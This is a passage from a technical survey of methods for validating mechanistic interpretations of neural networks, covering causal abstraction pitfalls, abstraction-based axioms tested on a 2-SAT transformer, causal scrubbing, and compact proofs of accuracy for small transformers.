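Three checks suggest otherwise. In the first, the researchers moved test sums to points throughout the two-dimensional space that the map had found and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two separate groups, but both lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Changing the answer by 10 required moving in a perpendicular direction. With the genuine grammatical number feature, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

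Deleting the two dimensions altogether lowered accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12 per cent on average. This suggests that the model hardly needs the original two dimensions for addition, but not conclusively, because language models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

The third check was to train the map to change the answer by an amount other than 10 when the carry changed. The map succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time for every whole number from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 3 when a carry disappears, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry in this way. The model may still compute a carry and store it non-linearly.

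These false features also generalise to new words. In a test on short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", the map made the topic appear to determine whether Llama judged the review positive or negative, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. The test used nouns and adjectives that were absent from training, yet swaps between topics raised the odds of the intended judgement about 37-fold. The match was imperfect, because swaps within a topic also shifted the judgement noticeably. However, testing on new vocabulary did not expose this alignment as it had exposed those with an untrained Pythia model.

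### When an inactive direction is harmless

The gender neuron example resembles an earlier objection to methods like distributed alignment search. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount it, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described "interpretability illusions" that combine two perpendicular directions, one that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and another that affects the output but normally has the same value on every input. Swapping along a line between them changes the output, as in the gender example. Makelov and colleagues considered such a feature unfaithful because it relies on the network's null space, the directions in which changing the activations doesn't affect later layers.

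Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that this need not be a fault, because a genuine representation may lie partly in the null space of the layers that read it. For instance, suppose two neurons are both −1 when a sentence's subject is singular and both +1 when it is plural, but only the first neuron has outgoing connections. The activations vary with number along the line at 45 degrees to the two neurons' axes. Swapping a plural subject into a singular sentence along this line changes (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which is what a plural sentence produces. Changing the second neuron has no effect on the output, but the explanation is still correct because both neurons represent number.

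If we leave the inactive neuron out of the swap, swapping the first neuron alone still changes the verb in this example. In the gender example, the swap then changes nothing, because n is the same in both sentences. So the reply by Wu and colleagues refutes a general rule against using the null space, but it does not justify the gender feature.

It also does not apply to parasite features outside the null space. A real language model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", so its gender direction affects the output, though not the verb. Checking whether a swap produces unusual activations may not help either, because a swap that makes n positive may put the model in a state that is common with plural subjects.

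Sutter, Yao and colleagues consider a feature parasitic if it joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the network. They admit that this is hard to define, but offer two signs of it: the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, or moving along one does not affect how the other steers the output. The first sign clearly applies to gender and verb number. It does not apply to the carry, which should change a sum by 10, so that case depends on the geometry and the other checks.

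### More than one correct description

Even without a parasite feature, a successful alignment may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it.

An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how two conflicting descriptions can both be exact. Their system for the equality task has two internal variables. D1 records whether x1 = x2. D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. Changing D1 does not affect the output, so the system seems to ignore the left equality.

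Another description of the same system uses D1 and a new variable, B2 = [D1 = D2]. On an ordinary run, B2 is true exactly when x3 = x4, and the output is true exactly when D1 and B2 agree. This is the algorithm that computes both equalities, and the left equality is half of its calculation. Changing D1 has different effects in the two descriptions because they hold different variables fixed. The original holds D2 fixed, so the output stays the same, while the new one holds B2 fixed, which forces D2 to change.

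If the network stores D1 and D2 as 0 or 1 in separate neurons, a restriction to linear maps excludes the new description, because no weighted sum of the two values can separate the cases where they agree from those where they differ. This is a reason to prefer the simpler description only for someone who already accepts the restriction.

Other ambiguities come from the data. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and outputs h1. If x1 and x2 are equal in every tested input, the algorithms "copy x1 and output it" and "copy x2 and output it" will both get a perfect score with their variable aligned to h1. The swaps show that h1 controls the output and h2 does not, but they can't show which input h1 depends on. Restricting the map does not help, because this alignment uses individual neurons and is already as simple as possible.

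Geiger, Harding and Icard's emphasis on prediction is more useful here. The two algorithms predict different outputs for the input (0, 1), where the network outputs 0, so testing that input is enough to choose between them, but the researcher has to think of it. In a large collection of text, many features nearly always occur together, and nobody has a complete list of them. A verifier whose specification allows (0, 1) would have to cover that input even if it appeared in no data.

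Coinciding inputs can also hide a cause. Suppose the network instead outputs 1 whenever at least one of the two neurons is 1. Take (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. Swapping in the source value for only one neuron leaves the other at 1, so the output does not change and each neuron looks irrelevant. Swapping both together would reveal their effect. With base and source reversed, swapping either neuron alone changes the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite work by Mueller (2024) showing that interventions can miss causes.

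## Checking a logic-solving transformer against axioms from program analysis

Interchange-intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so it does not directly show whether a network's internal values match the algorithm's. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of a valid interpretation that compares both outputs and internal values. They model the definition on abstract interpretation, the theory of approximate program analysis, and apply it to a small transformer that solves logic problems.

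### Two maps and four axioms

Abstract interpretation uses two maps. The abstraction map α turns a set of concrete states into one abstract description, and the concretisation map γ turns a description back into the set of all states that fit it. With intervals, α turns the set {1, 3} into [1, 3], and γ turns [1, 3] into every number from 1 to 3. The result contains the whole original set, along with other numbers such as 2. An analysis is sound if its abstract description still covers every possible concrete state after each step.

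Palumbo and colleagues keep the two maps but define them differently. Their α turns the activations at some point in a network into symbols that a person can read, such as a list of clauses. Their γ turns such symbols into a single setting of the activations rather than a set of settings.

They divide the network t and the interpretation h into the same number of steps. For an input x, let a and b be the network's activations just before and just after step i. Let α and γ be the maps for the point after the step, and α′ the abstraction map for the point before it. Let h_i be the interpretation's own step i, H_i(x) the result of running its first i steps from the input, and R the rest of the network. Each of these equations must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for every step, when x comes from a chosen distribution:

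1. Prefix equivalence: α(b) = H_i(x). The interpretation's first i steps give the symbols found in the network.
2. Component equivalence: α(b) = h_i(α′(a)). Step i alone gives those symbols when it starts from the network's own activations.
3. Prefix replaceability: R(γ(H_i(x))) = t(x). Replacing the network's first i steps with the interpretation's leaves the output unchanged.
4. Component replaceability: R(γ(h_i(α′(a)))) = t(x). Replacing only step i leaves the output unchanged.

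Axioms 1 and 2 concern the internal steps, and axioms 3 and 4 concern the output. Axioms 1 and 3 are necessary because small errors can add up. If each step gives the wrong symbols on at most 1 per cent of inputs, the first i steps together can be wrong on up to i per cent, so axiom 2 guarantees nothing about a chain of 100 steps. Without further assumptions, axiom 4 does not imply even a weak version of axiom 3.

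To estimate ε, Palumbo and colleagues count disagreements on test inputs and report the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval. They also sketch, but do not test, two stricter axioms. These would require that the interpretation can be compiled back into a network with the same architecture or the same weights.

### A parser, 34 neurons and an "or"

The transformer's task is 2-SAT. A formula is a list of clauses, each joining two literals (a variable or its negation) with "or". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For example, "(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)" is satisfiable because both clauses are true when x0 is true and the other two variables are false. Palumbo and colleagues used random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, so each formula has at most 32 possible assignments. Their two-layer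 transformer classified 99.76 per cent of test formulas correctly.

Attention moves information between tokens. In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attends mostly to itself and the literal before it, which suggests that the network assembles each clause there. The second layer then attends to these positions. Its MLP has 512 hidden neurons, but only 34 noticeably affect the answer. All 34 push towards "satisfiable", and each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy.

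The proposed algorithm therefore parses the formula into clauses, evaluates the clauses under various assignments to get 34 true-or-false values, and answers "satisfiable" if any value is true.

Palumbo and colleagues tested two versions of the middle step. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and is true if any of them satisfies the formula. The list for neuron 10 is TFFFF, TFTFF and TTFFF, where the letters give the values of x0 to x4. The other version uses small decision trees, which allow exceptions. For example, neuron 36 is true if TTFFF satisfies the formula and FTFTF does not.

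### The measured errors

The table gives the upper limits on ε in per cent.

| Axiom | Parse | Evaluate, trees | Evaluate, lists | Answer, trees | Answer, lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| 2. Component equivalence | 0.004 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | 4.18 | 1.28 | 0.29 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| 4. Component replaceability | 4.18 | 1.28 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

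To test the parser, Palumbo and colleagues computed a typical activation vector for every possible clause. Their α finds the typical vector closest to the network's own, and it recovered the right clauses in all of the roughly 80,000 test formulas when "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" count as the same clause. If the order must also match, the error is 84.9 per cent, but the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer. In the other direction, γ inserts the typical vectors and sets every other position to its average, which changed the network's answer on about 4 per cent of formulas.

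The middle step has the largest errors. Here α maps a neuron's activation to true if it exceeds 0.5, and all 34 values must match. With the trees, at least one value was wrong on about 18 per cent of formulas. An error rate of only 0.6 per cent per neuron would produce this result if the errors were independent.

A more serious problem is that γ has to inflate activations. It sets every true neuron to 2, well above the threshold of 0.5 and often above the neuron's real activation. Without this boost, the substitution changed the answer on 24.9 per cent of formulas with the trees and 13.5 per cent with the lists. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes depends on moderate activations from several neurons at once, so its last step is closer to a weighted sum than to "or".

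The trees predict the neurons better, but the lists predict the answers better because the published lists together contain all 32 assignments. With these lists, the simpler version answers "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so it disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. The disagreement rate of 0.29 per cent is close to the network's error rate of 0.24 per cent on its main test set. Any other correct 2-SAT solver would predict the network's answers equally well, so this figure is not evidence for the proposed mechanism.

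In the tree version, however, TFTFF never counts as evidence that a formula is satisfiable. Suppose a formula contains the clauses (x0 or x1), (x0 or not x1), (not x0 or not x1), (not x0 or x2), (not x0 or not x3) and (not x0 or not x4). Only TFTFF satisfies all six. If TFTFF also satisfies the other four clauses, the formula is satisfiable, but the tree version classifies it as unsatisfiable. The tree version always fails on formulas of this kind, even though its average error is about 1 per cent.

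The definition doesn't include a threshold for how small ε must be. A single ε has to cover every axiom and every step. The tree version is therefore valid to within 18.2 per cent and the simpler version to within 30.9 per cent, even though the simpler version is the one that solves the task.

Palumbo and colleagues also deliberately introduced errors by making the interpretation's parser replace each clause with a random one 1 per cent of the time. With ten clauses, this corrupts almost 10 per cent of formulas. The later steps scored the same as before on axioms 2 and 4, which start each step from the network's own activations. But under axiom 1, the tree version's error in the final answer rose from 1.28 to 3.15 per cent. Adding up the errors of single steps would have overestimated the final error, because most of the corrupted clauses did not change the answer.

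### Modular addition and the choice of what counts as equal

The second case is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 60 gives 7. According to an earlier analysis by Nanda and colleagues (2023), the network represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies, uses trigonometric identities to combine these into a representation of the sum, and picks the answer that fits best. Palumbo and colleagues found no violations of their axioms on the test inputs, which puts ε below 0.034 per cent. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible inputs, so they could have tested them all.

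However, this result depends on what counts as equal, because the intermediate values are continuous and never match exactly. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on the later steps of both the network and the algorithm. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, that step failed axioms 1 and 2 on every input tested. The looser definition makes the internal test largely another test of the output, and they acknowledge that it limits what axioms 1 and 2 can check.

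### From enclosure to sampling

The axioms keep abstract interpretation's two maps and its step-by-step checking of a program, but they don't require enclosure. Because γ returns a single setting of the activations, the interpretation doesn't have to cover the other settings the network can reach. The axioms also replace a condition on all inputs with an equality that may fail on a fraction ε of them.

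That fraction can still cover many formulas. There are more than 10¹⁹ ways to write ten clauses over five variables, so even the parser's error limit of 0.004 per cent allows hundreds of trillions of failures. The limit also applies only to formulas drawn in the same way as the test set.

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) applies a probabilistic branch of program analysis to neural networks. This method pairs a linear abstraction map with its pseudo-inverse, the closest available substitute for an inverse. The axioms rely on ordinary sampling instead.

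One part of the 2-SAT study does cover every formula. Palumbo and colleagues used the first layer's weights to show that the final colon always gives each token between 0.0209 and 0.0285 of its attention, close to the 0.0244 that perfectly even attention would give. They also showed that the second literal of a clause always gives most of its attention to its own clause, except in the first clause, where the rest goes to an uninformative opening bracket. These are worst-case bounds of the kind that verifiers compute. They support the account of the parser but do not prove any of the axioms, because that would require similar bounds for the rest of the network.

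### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests interpretations without either map. The investigator states which parts of the network correspond to which steps of the interpretation, and the method replaces activations in every way that should be harmless if that correspondence is right.

Suppose we hypothesize that part A of a network checks whether the first input exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second input, and part C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both begin with a number above 3, so A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The method makes all such replacements at once, working back from the output and drawing new random inputs for each path through the network. It then compares the network's average loss, a measure of its error, with the loss before the replacements.

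Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. On a scale where 100 per cent is the original performance and 0 per cent is the performance with shuffled labels, two detailed hypotheses scored 88 and 84 per cent, and their combination scored 72. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so they are harder to satisfy. The researchers also studied induction, in which a language model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The standard account recovered only 35 per cent of performance, and several corrections raised that to 86 per cent.

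Causal scrubbing accepts some interpretations that the axioms reject. In one example that Palumbo and colleagues discuss, a network receives two positive numbers, x0 and x1, computes 1/x0 and 1/x1, and checks whether the first is smaller. The interpretation keeps x0 and x1 as they are and checks whether x0 is larger. Causal scrubbing only swaps activations between inputs with the same x0, or the same x1, so the swapped reciprocals are equal and the network's output doesn't change. Interchange interventions also give this interpretation a perfect score.

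The axioms can distinguish the two if α must be linear. The map α(u) = 3 − 2u turns the reciprocals of 1 and 2 back into 1 and 2, but it turns the reciprocal of 4 into 2.5, and no linear map gets all three right. Only the internal comparison exposes the difference, since γ(x) = −x would satisfy axioms 3 and 4 on every input. If α can be any function, it can compute 1/u, and the wrong interpretation satisfies all four axioms. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found the same dilemma about flexible maps in causal abstraction.

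Averaging the loss can also hide errors. Suppose the task is to say whether two random bits differ, but the network outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. Under the false hypothesis that it outputs the second bit, causal scrubbing can randomise the first. The network is still right half the time, so the hypothesis scores 100 per cent. Checking the axioms involves comparing the interpretation with the network on each input, which shows that they disagree on half.

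The axioms can also accept a false claim that causal scrubbing rejects. Let x1 and x2 each be 1 or −1, and let two hidden neurons hold u = x1 + 10·x2 and v = 10·x2. The network outputs the sign of u − v, which is always x1. The false claim is that u represents x1 and v is irrelevant. The value of u is 11 or −9 when x1 is 1, and 9 or −11 when x1 is −1, so α can read x1 from u alone. Let γ set u to its average for the given x1, which is x1 itself, and v to its average, 0. All four axioms hold on every input. The claim is false because v cancels the 10·x2 term in u. Causal scrubbing takes u and v from different inputs, so the 10·x2 terms often fail to cancel, and the output is wrong a quarter of the time.

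A wrong account of one part can also pass if a redundant part hides the effect of the replacement, as in the earlier network that outputs 1 whenever either neuron is 1. Palumbo and colleagues sketch an axiom that involves replacing several parts at once, but they cannot yet evaluate it efficiently.

### Definitions of an explanation

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* defines an explanation as an algorithm and an account of where the network carries it out. Causal abstraction, causal scrubbing and the axioms all fit this definition and differ mainly in what they change and compare.

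In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare interpretations without having to state the algorithm. They consider two interpretations equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other, and they estimate this by comparing the internal representations of many variants of each network. They tested this on 600 small transformers built from six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. The similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Such a test could show that an explanation of a small model also applies to a larger one, but someone must still find and validate that explanation.

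Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability within months. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and he doubts that anyone will. OpenAI researchers have tried to make the problem easier by training language models in which most weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small circuits in these models, but even these are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. The paper instead evaluates each circuit by setting the components outside it to their averages.

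## Turning an interpretation into a proof of accuracy: the maximum-of-four transformer

An interpretation that passes tests on sampled inputs may still fail on others. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an interpretation to prove how often a small transformer is right over all its possible inputs.

The transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, and the average accuracy was 0.9992. There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. The researchers compared 102 proof strategies to find out whether understanding the network makes a shorter proof of its accuracy possible.

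### How the transformer finds the maximum

The network has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. The head gives each of the four numbers a score that depends on that number and on the last number in the sequence. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total to get attention weights that add up to 1. Each number influences the output in proportion to its weight. The last number also has a small effect on the output that bypasses the head.

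Larger numbers get higher scores, almost regardless of the last number. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. If position has no effect, the 50 in (50, 49, 47, 20) receives about 76 per cent of the attention. The head also usually copies the number it attends to, raising that number's output score more than any other's. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only if the maximum is that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

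The scores form a table with a row for each of the 64 possible last numbers and a column for each of the 64 numbers that the head can attend to. A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of simple patterns, in which each entry is the product of a value for its row and a value for its column. The singular values measure how strong the patterns are. Across the 151 models, the largest singular value averaged about 7,800 and the second largest about 13. In the strongest pattern, the row values are nearly equal and the column values rise with the number, which matches the interpretation. Position also seems unimportant, since removing its effect on the scores left the average accuracy at 0.9993.

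### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

These measurements support the interpretation, but they don't bound how much the rest of the network could reduce accuracy. To get a proof, Gross and colleagues set whatever the interpretation leaves unexplained to the values that would reduce accuracy most. Causal scrubbing instead fills in such parts with values from random inputs, so it measures the typical drop in accuracy.

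Suppose the explained part of the network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of every other answer on some input. If the unexplained parts can reduce this lead by at most 3 points, the input counts as correct. If they might reduce it by 6, the input counts as wrong, even if the network gets it right. The share of inputs that count as correct is a lower bound on accuracy.

Each proof combines a calculation with a general theorem that, for any transformer with this architecture, the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy. Running the calculation on one model's weights gives a lower bound on that model's accuracy, and Gross and colleagues use the number of operations as a measure of the proof's length. The theorem does not assume that the interpretation is right, so a false interpretation makes the bound low but still valid. The method is therefore sound in the same sense as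 bound propagation, although the theorem is about real numbers and the calculations used floating-point arithmetic. Gross and colleagues leave that gap for later work.

The calculation also divides the inputs into groups and bounds the accuracy on each, so anyone who expects some sequences to be more common than others can reweight the groups to get a bound for that distribution.

### Why three distinct numbers are enough

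The brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence. It needs no interpretation and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers instead of four, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸, far more than anyone could carry out.

A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers, namely the maximum, the last number and one other. To see why this is enough, consider any wrong answer. Let v be the amount by which a number would raise that answer's score relative to the right one's if it received all the attention, and let w be the number's attention before dividing by the total. The head's overall effect is the average of the v values, weighted by w. Ignoring the last number's direct effect, the model avoids the wrong answer if this average is negative.

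Suppose the maximum and the last number together have a weight of 10 and an average push of −20. One of the other two numbers has w = 3 and v = 30, and the other has w = 1 and v = 40. The overall push is

(10 × (−20) + 3 × 30 + 1 × 40) / (10 + 3 + 1) = −70/14 = −5.

If both of the other numbers had w = 3 and v = 30, the push would be −20/16 = −1.25. If both had w = 1 and v = 40, it would be −120/12 = −10. The mixed sequence's push of −5 lies between these two values. This always happens, because the mixed push equals the sum of the two numerators divided by the sum of the two denominators, here −140/28 = −5, and a fraction formed this way from two fractions with positive denominators lies between them.

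So if the model avoids a wrong answer on both simpler sequences, it also does so on the mixed one. Repeating the argument reduces longer sequences to the same form. The paper's version also accounts for the effect of position on attention.

This leaves about 179,000 combinations of the maximum, the last number, the other number and how often the other number appears. The calculation finds which other numbers are safe in each situation, then counts every sequence that contains only safe ones. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The bound averages 0.953, which is below the true accuracy partly because the calculation assumes the worst about position. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

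The method also works on longer sequences. For models that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers, the average bounds were 0.941, 0.914 and 0.884, and each took less than two minutes to compute. However, the cubic proof relies mainly on the form of the attention calculation and makes little use of what the researchers learned about the weights.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Because a sub-cubic proof can't examine every combination of three numbers, it relies on how quickly attention decreases for numbers further below the maximum. In one model the researchers examined closely, a number other than the maximum could typically favor a wrong answer by up to about 43 points, before accounting for attention. A number just below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, which reduces this effect to about 13 points. For a number four places below, the effect is about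 0.3 points. Copying the maximum usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points.

The proof can therefore assume the worst case for every number well below the maximum, without checking each one's effect. It does not cover sequences in which another number is too close to the maximum, which for this model are about 7 per cent of all sequences.

More is lost when the proof adds two quantities that depend on the same variable. Suppose f depends on x and y, g depends on y and z, and the proof needs a lower bound on f + g without trying every combination of x, y and z. Let f be 10 or 11 when y is 1, and 0 or 1 when y is 2. Let g be −10 or −8 when y is 1, and 0 or 1 when y is 2. The true minimum of f + g is 0. Adding the separate minima gives −10, because f reaches its minimum of 0 when y is 2 and g reaches its minimum of −10 when y is 1.

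The "mean+diff" trick splits g into its average over z and the difference from that average. The average is −9 when y is 1 and 0.5 when y is 2, so f plus the average is at least 0.5. The difference is never below −1, so f + g ≥ −0.5, which is much closer to 0. The trick works well here because g depends mostly on y, which is the sort of fact we can learn from an interpretation. If g depended mostly on z, the bound would still be valid but might be worse than the simple one.

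This trick doubled the average bound of the sub-cubic proof at about the same cost:

| Proof | Operations | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 |
| Direct effect simplified, good limit on the remainder | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Direct effect simplified, poor limit on the remainder | 2²¹ | 0.000003 |

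The last two proofs replace the direct effect of the last number with its main patterns and differ in how they bound the remainder. The better one bounds how far the remainder can separate two possible answers. The other uses only the remainder's largest singular value, and its accuracy bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are presumably sequences that repeat one number four times, which the calculation handles separately. Both proofs apply to the same networks, which are almost always right, so a low bound may reflect a weak proof rather than a poor network.

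Proofs of the same length gave better bounds for models that fit the interpretation more closely. Gross and colleagues measured the fit by dividing the largest singular value of the score table by the second largest. For the kind of proof that showed the pattern most clearly, this ratio explained 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds, but raising the ratio by 100 raised the bound by only about 2 percentage points.

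Across different kinds of proof, the relationship was reversed. The shorter proofs used more of the interpretation but gave worse bounds. This is because each simplification leaves out some detail of the network, and the proof has to use the worst case for that detail.

### How small errors grow

The main obstacle was error with no structure that the researchers could describe. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and a shorter proof has to avoid multiplying them all out because that takes too long. Gross and colleagues therefore removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and tried to bound the size of the product of what was left.

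In the model they examined closely, this leftover product could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 before the scaling that attention applies, so the largest real error has the same effect as changing a number by about a quarter. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four leftover matrices gives an upper limit of 43 on this error. Using a cruder measure of each matrix's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives a limit of 2,732. That is equivalent to changing a number by about 390, although the numbers cover a range of only 63.

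These limits are so loose because they assume that every matrix amplifies the error as much as it can and passes it on in the direction that the next matrix amplifies most. In the actual network the directions seem largely unrelated, so this does not happen. But a proof has to rule it out, and the researchers knew no good way to do that without multiplying the matrices.

A better method, which tracks the largest difference between scores from one matrix to the next, gave a limit of 97, or about 14 steps. A proof with this limit can establish that the model is correct only when the maximum leads by about 14 steps, as it does in about 39 per cent of sequences. Proofs of this kind had an average accuracy bound of 0.316.

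The problem is likely to get worse with depth. Overestimating the error threefold in each of four stages overestimates the result 81-fold, and this transformer has only one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a real network. If so, better interpretations would not solve the problem.

### Modular addition and permutations

The maximum-of-four transformer has no MLP, and MLPs are especially hard to describe briefly. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that has an MLP and adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but they had confirmed the connection between them only by running the MLP on every input.

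Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. Let a and b be the inputs, c a possible answer, and k one of the few frequencies that the network uses. Then

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron evaluates the curve under the integral at one angle φ, and its weights set the width of a rectangle there. Adding up the neurons gives the approximate area under the curve. The trained weights fit this account well. The angle in a neuron's outgoing weights was almost exactly twice the angle in its incoming weights, as the formula requires, and the angles were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

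The error of such an approximation depends on how wide the rectangles are and how steep the curve is. A program can bound both from the weights, without running the network on all 59² = 3,481 inputs. Yip and colleagues computed an error bound in time proportional to the number of weights. It was smaller than the quantity being approximated, so it was not vacuous. But it covers only the error in the MLP's output and does not by itself give a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

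Proofs can also help compare rival interpretations. Two research teams studied small networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, for instance by applying one rearrangement of five objects after another, and proposed conflicting explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this dispute to argue that interpretability needs agreed criteria for choosing between explanations. They consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take many of these criteria into account.

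Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) had already examined the dispute in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, and found a structure that both explanations had missed. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from a small set, and every element of the group only rearranges the vectors in that set. When the group consists of the rearrangements of five objects, one such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

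In an idealised network with this structure, the score of an answer z to the inputs x and y depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z is correct. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin on all 120² = 14,400 inputs, so checking one input is enough. The verifier then bounds how far the real network can depart from the ideal one, and counts an input as correct if a departure that large could not erase the lead. As in the maximum-of-four study, the verifier must return a valid bound even if the interpretation is wrong.

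This method ran three times faster than brute force and proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. This suggests those explanations are incomplete but does not refute them, since someone might find a better way to turn them into proofs.

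### Estimates that presume independence

One response to the build-up of errors is to estimate their likely total instead of assuming the worst case. A hundred independent errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, typically add up to about plus or minus 10, while the worst case is 100. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked whether a general method could make such estimates by treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. These estimates can be far closer to the truth than a worst-case bound, but they aren't sound because they can be wrong in either direction. Gross and colleagues suggest this approach as a possible way around their main obstacle.

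The Alignment Research Center, which funded their study, has since tested the idea on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output for normally distributed inputs. They calculate the estimate from the weights, whereas the usual approach is to run the network on many random inputs and take the mean.

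The average output of the two-neuron network from the first section, ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), can be calculated by hand. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, each ReLU has an average of about 0.399, so the total is 3 × 0.399, or about 1.2. Deeper networks need more information, because the outputs of one layer's neurons depend on one another when they enter the next layer. The method describes these relationships with quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. The method updates the cumulants layer by layer and leaves out those above a chosen order, in effect assuming that the neurons have no more complicated relationships.

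For networks with a fixed number of layers, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that their method can reach a given average error with less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the width of the network. The proof requires a sufficiently small error and polynomial activation functions, whereas the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

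The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers changed the network so that its average output was the probability that a certain value exceeded a threshold. When that probability is below 1 in 5,695, guessing zero is better than estimating it from 5,695 random samples. With a similar amount of computation, the new method had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities about 100 times smaller than that, or roughly 1 in 570,000, and it continued to beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

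Random tests of the network M in the first section tended to miss its rare corner for the same reason that sampling fails here. But the new method's guarantees apply only to random weights, so they don't cover M, which was designed to have that corner. When the researchers used the method to train a network with 8 neurons per layer to imitate one with 16, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stopped being random during training.

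Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that estimates based on a network's mechanism can always match or beat those from any other method, if they can also use the history of how the network got its weights. They call this bold, since it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They expect estimates to need this history for both trained networks and networks designed by an adversary. Without it, an estimate that assumes independence could miss the relationships an adversary built in.

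## Finding circuits that provably match an image classifier

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a program to search an image classifier for a small part that behaves like the whole. A verifier proves the match before anyone has interpreted that part, whereas Gross and colleagues had to understand their transformer before they could write a short proof about it.

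A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to produce a given behaviour. The components can be single neurons or larger units, such as the filters of a convolutional network, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in the image. To test a circuit, researchers leave its components running and fix the activations of all the others, a step known as patching. They usually set each fixed activation to zero, its average over some data, or its value on another input. Then they compare the circuit's output with the full network's on a sample of inputs.

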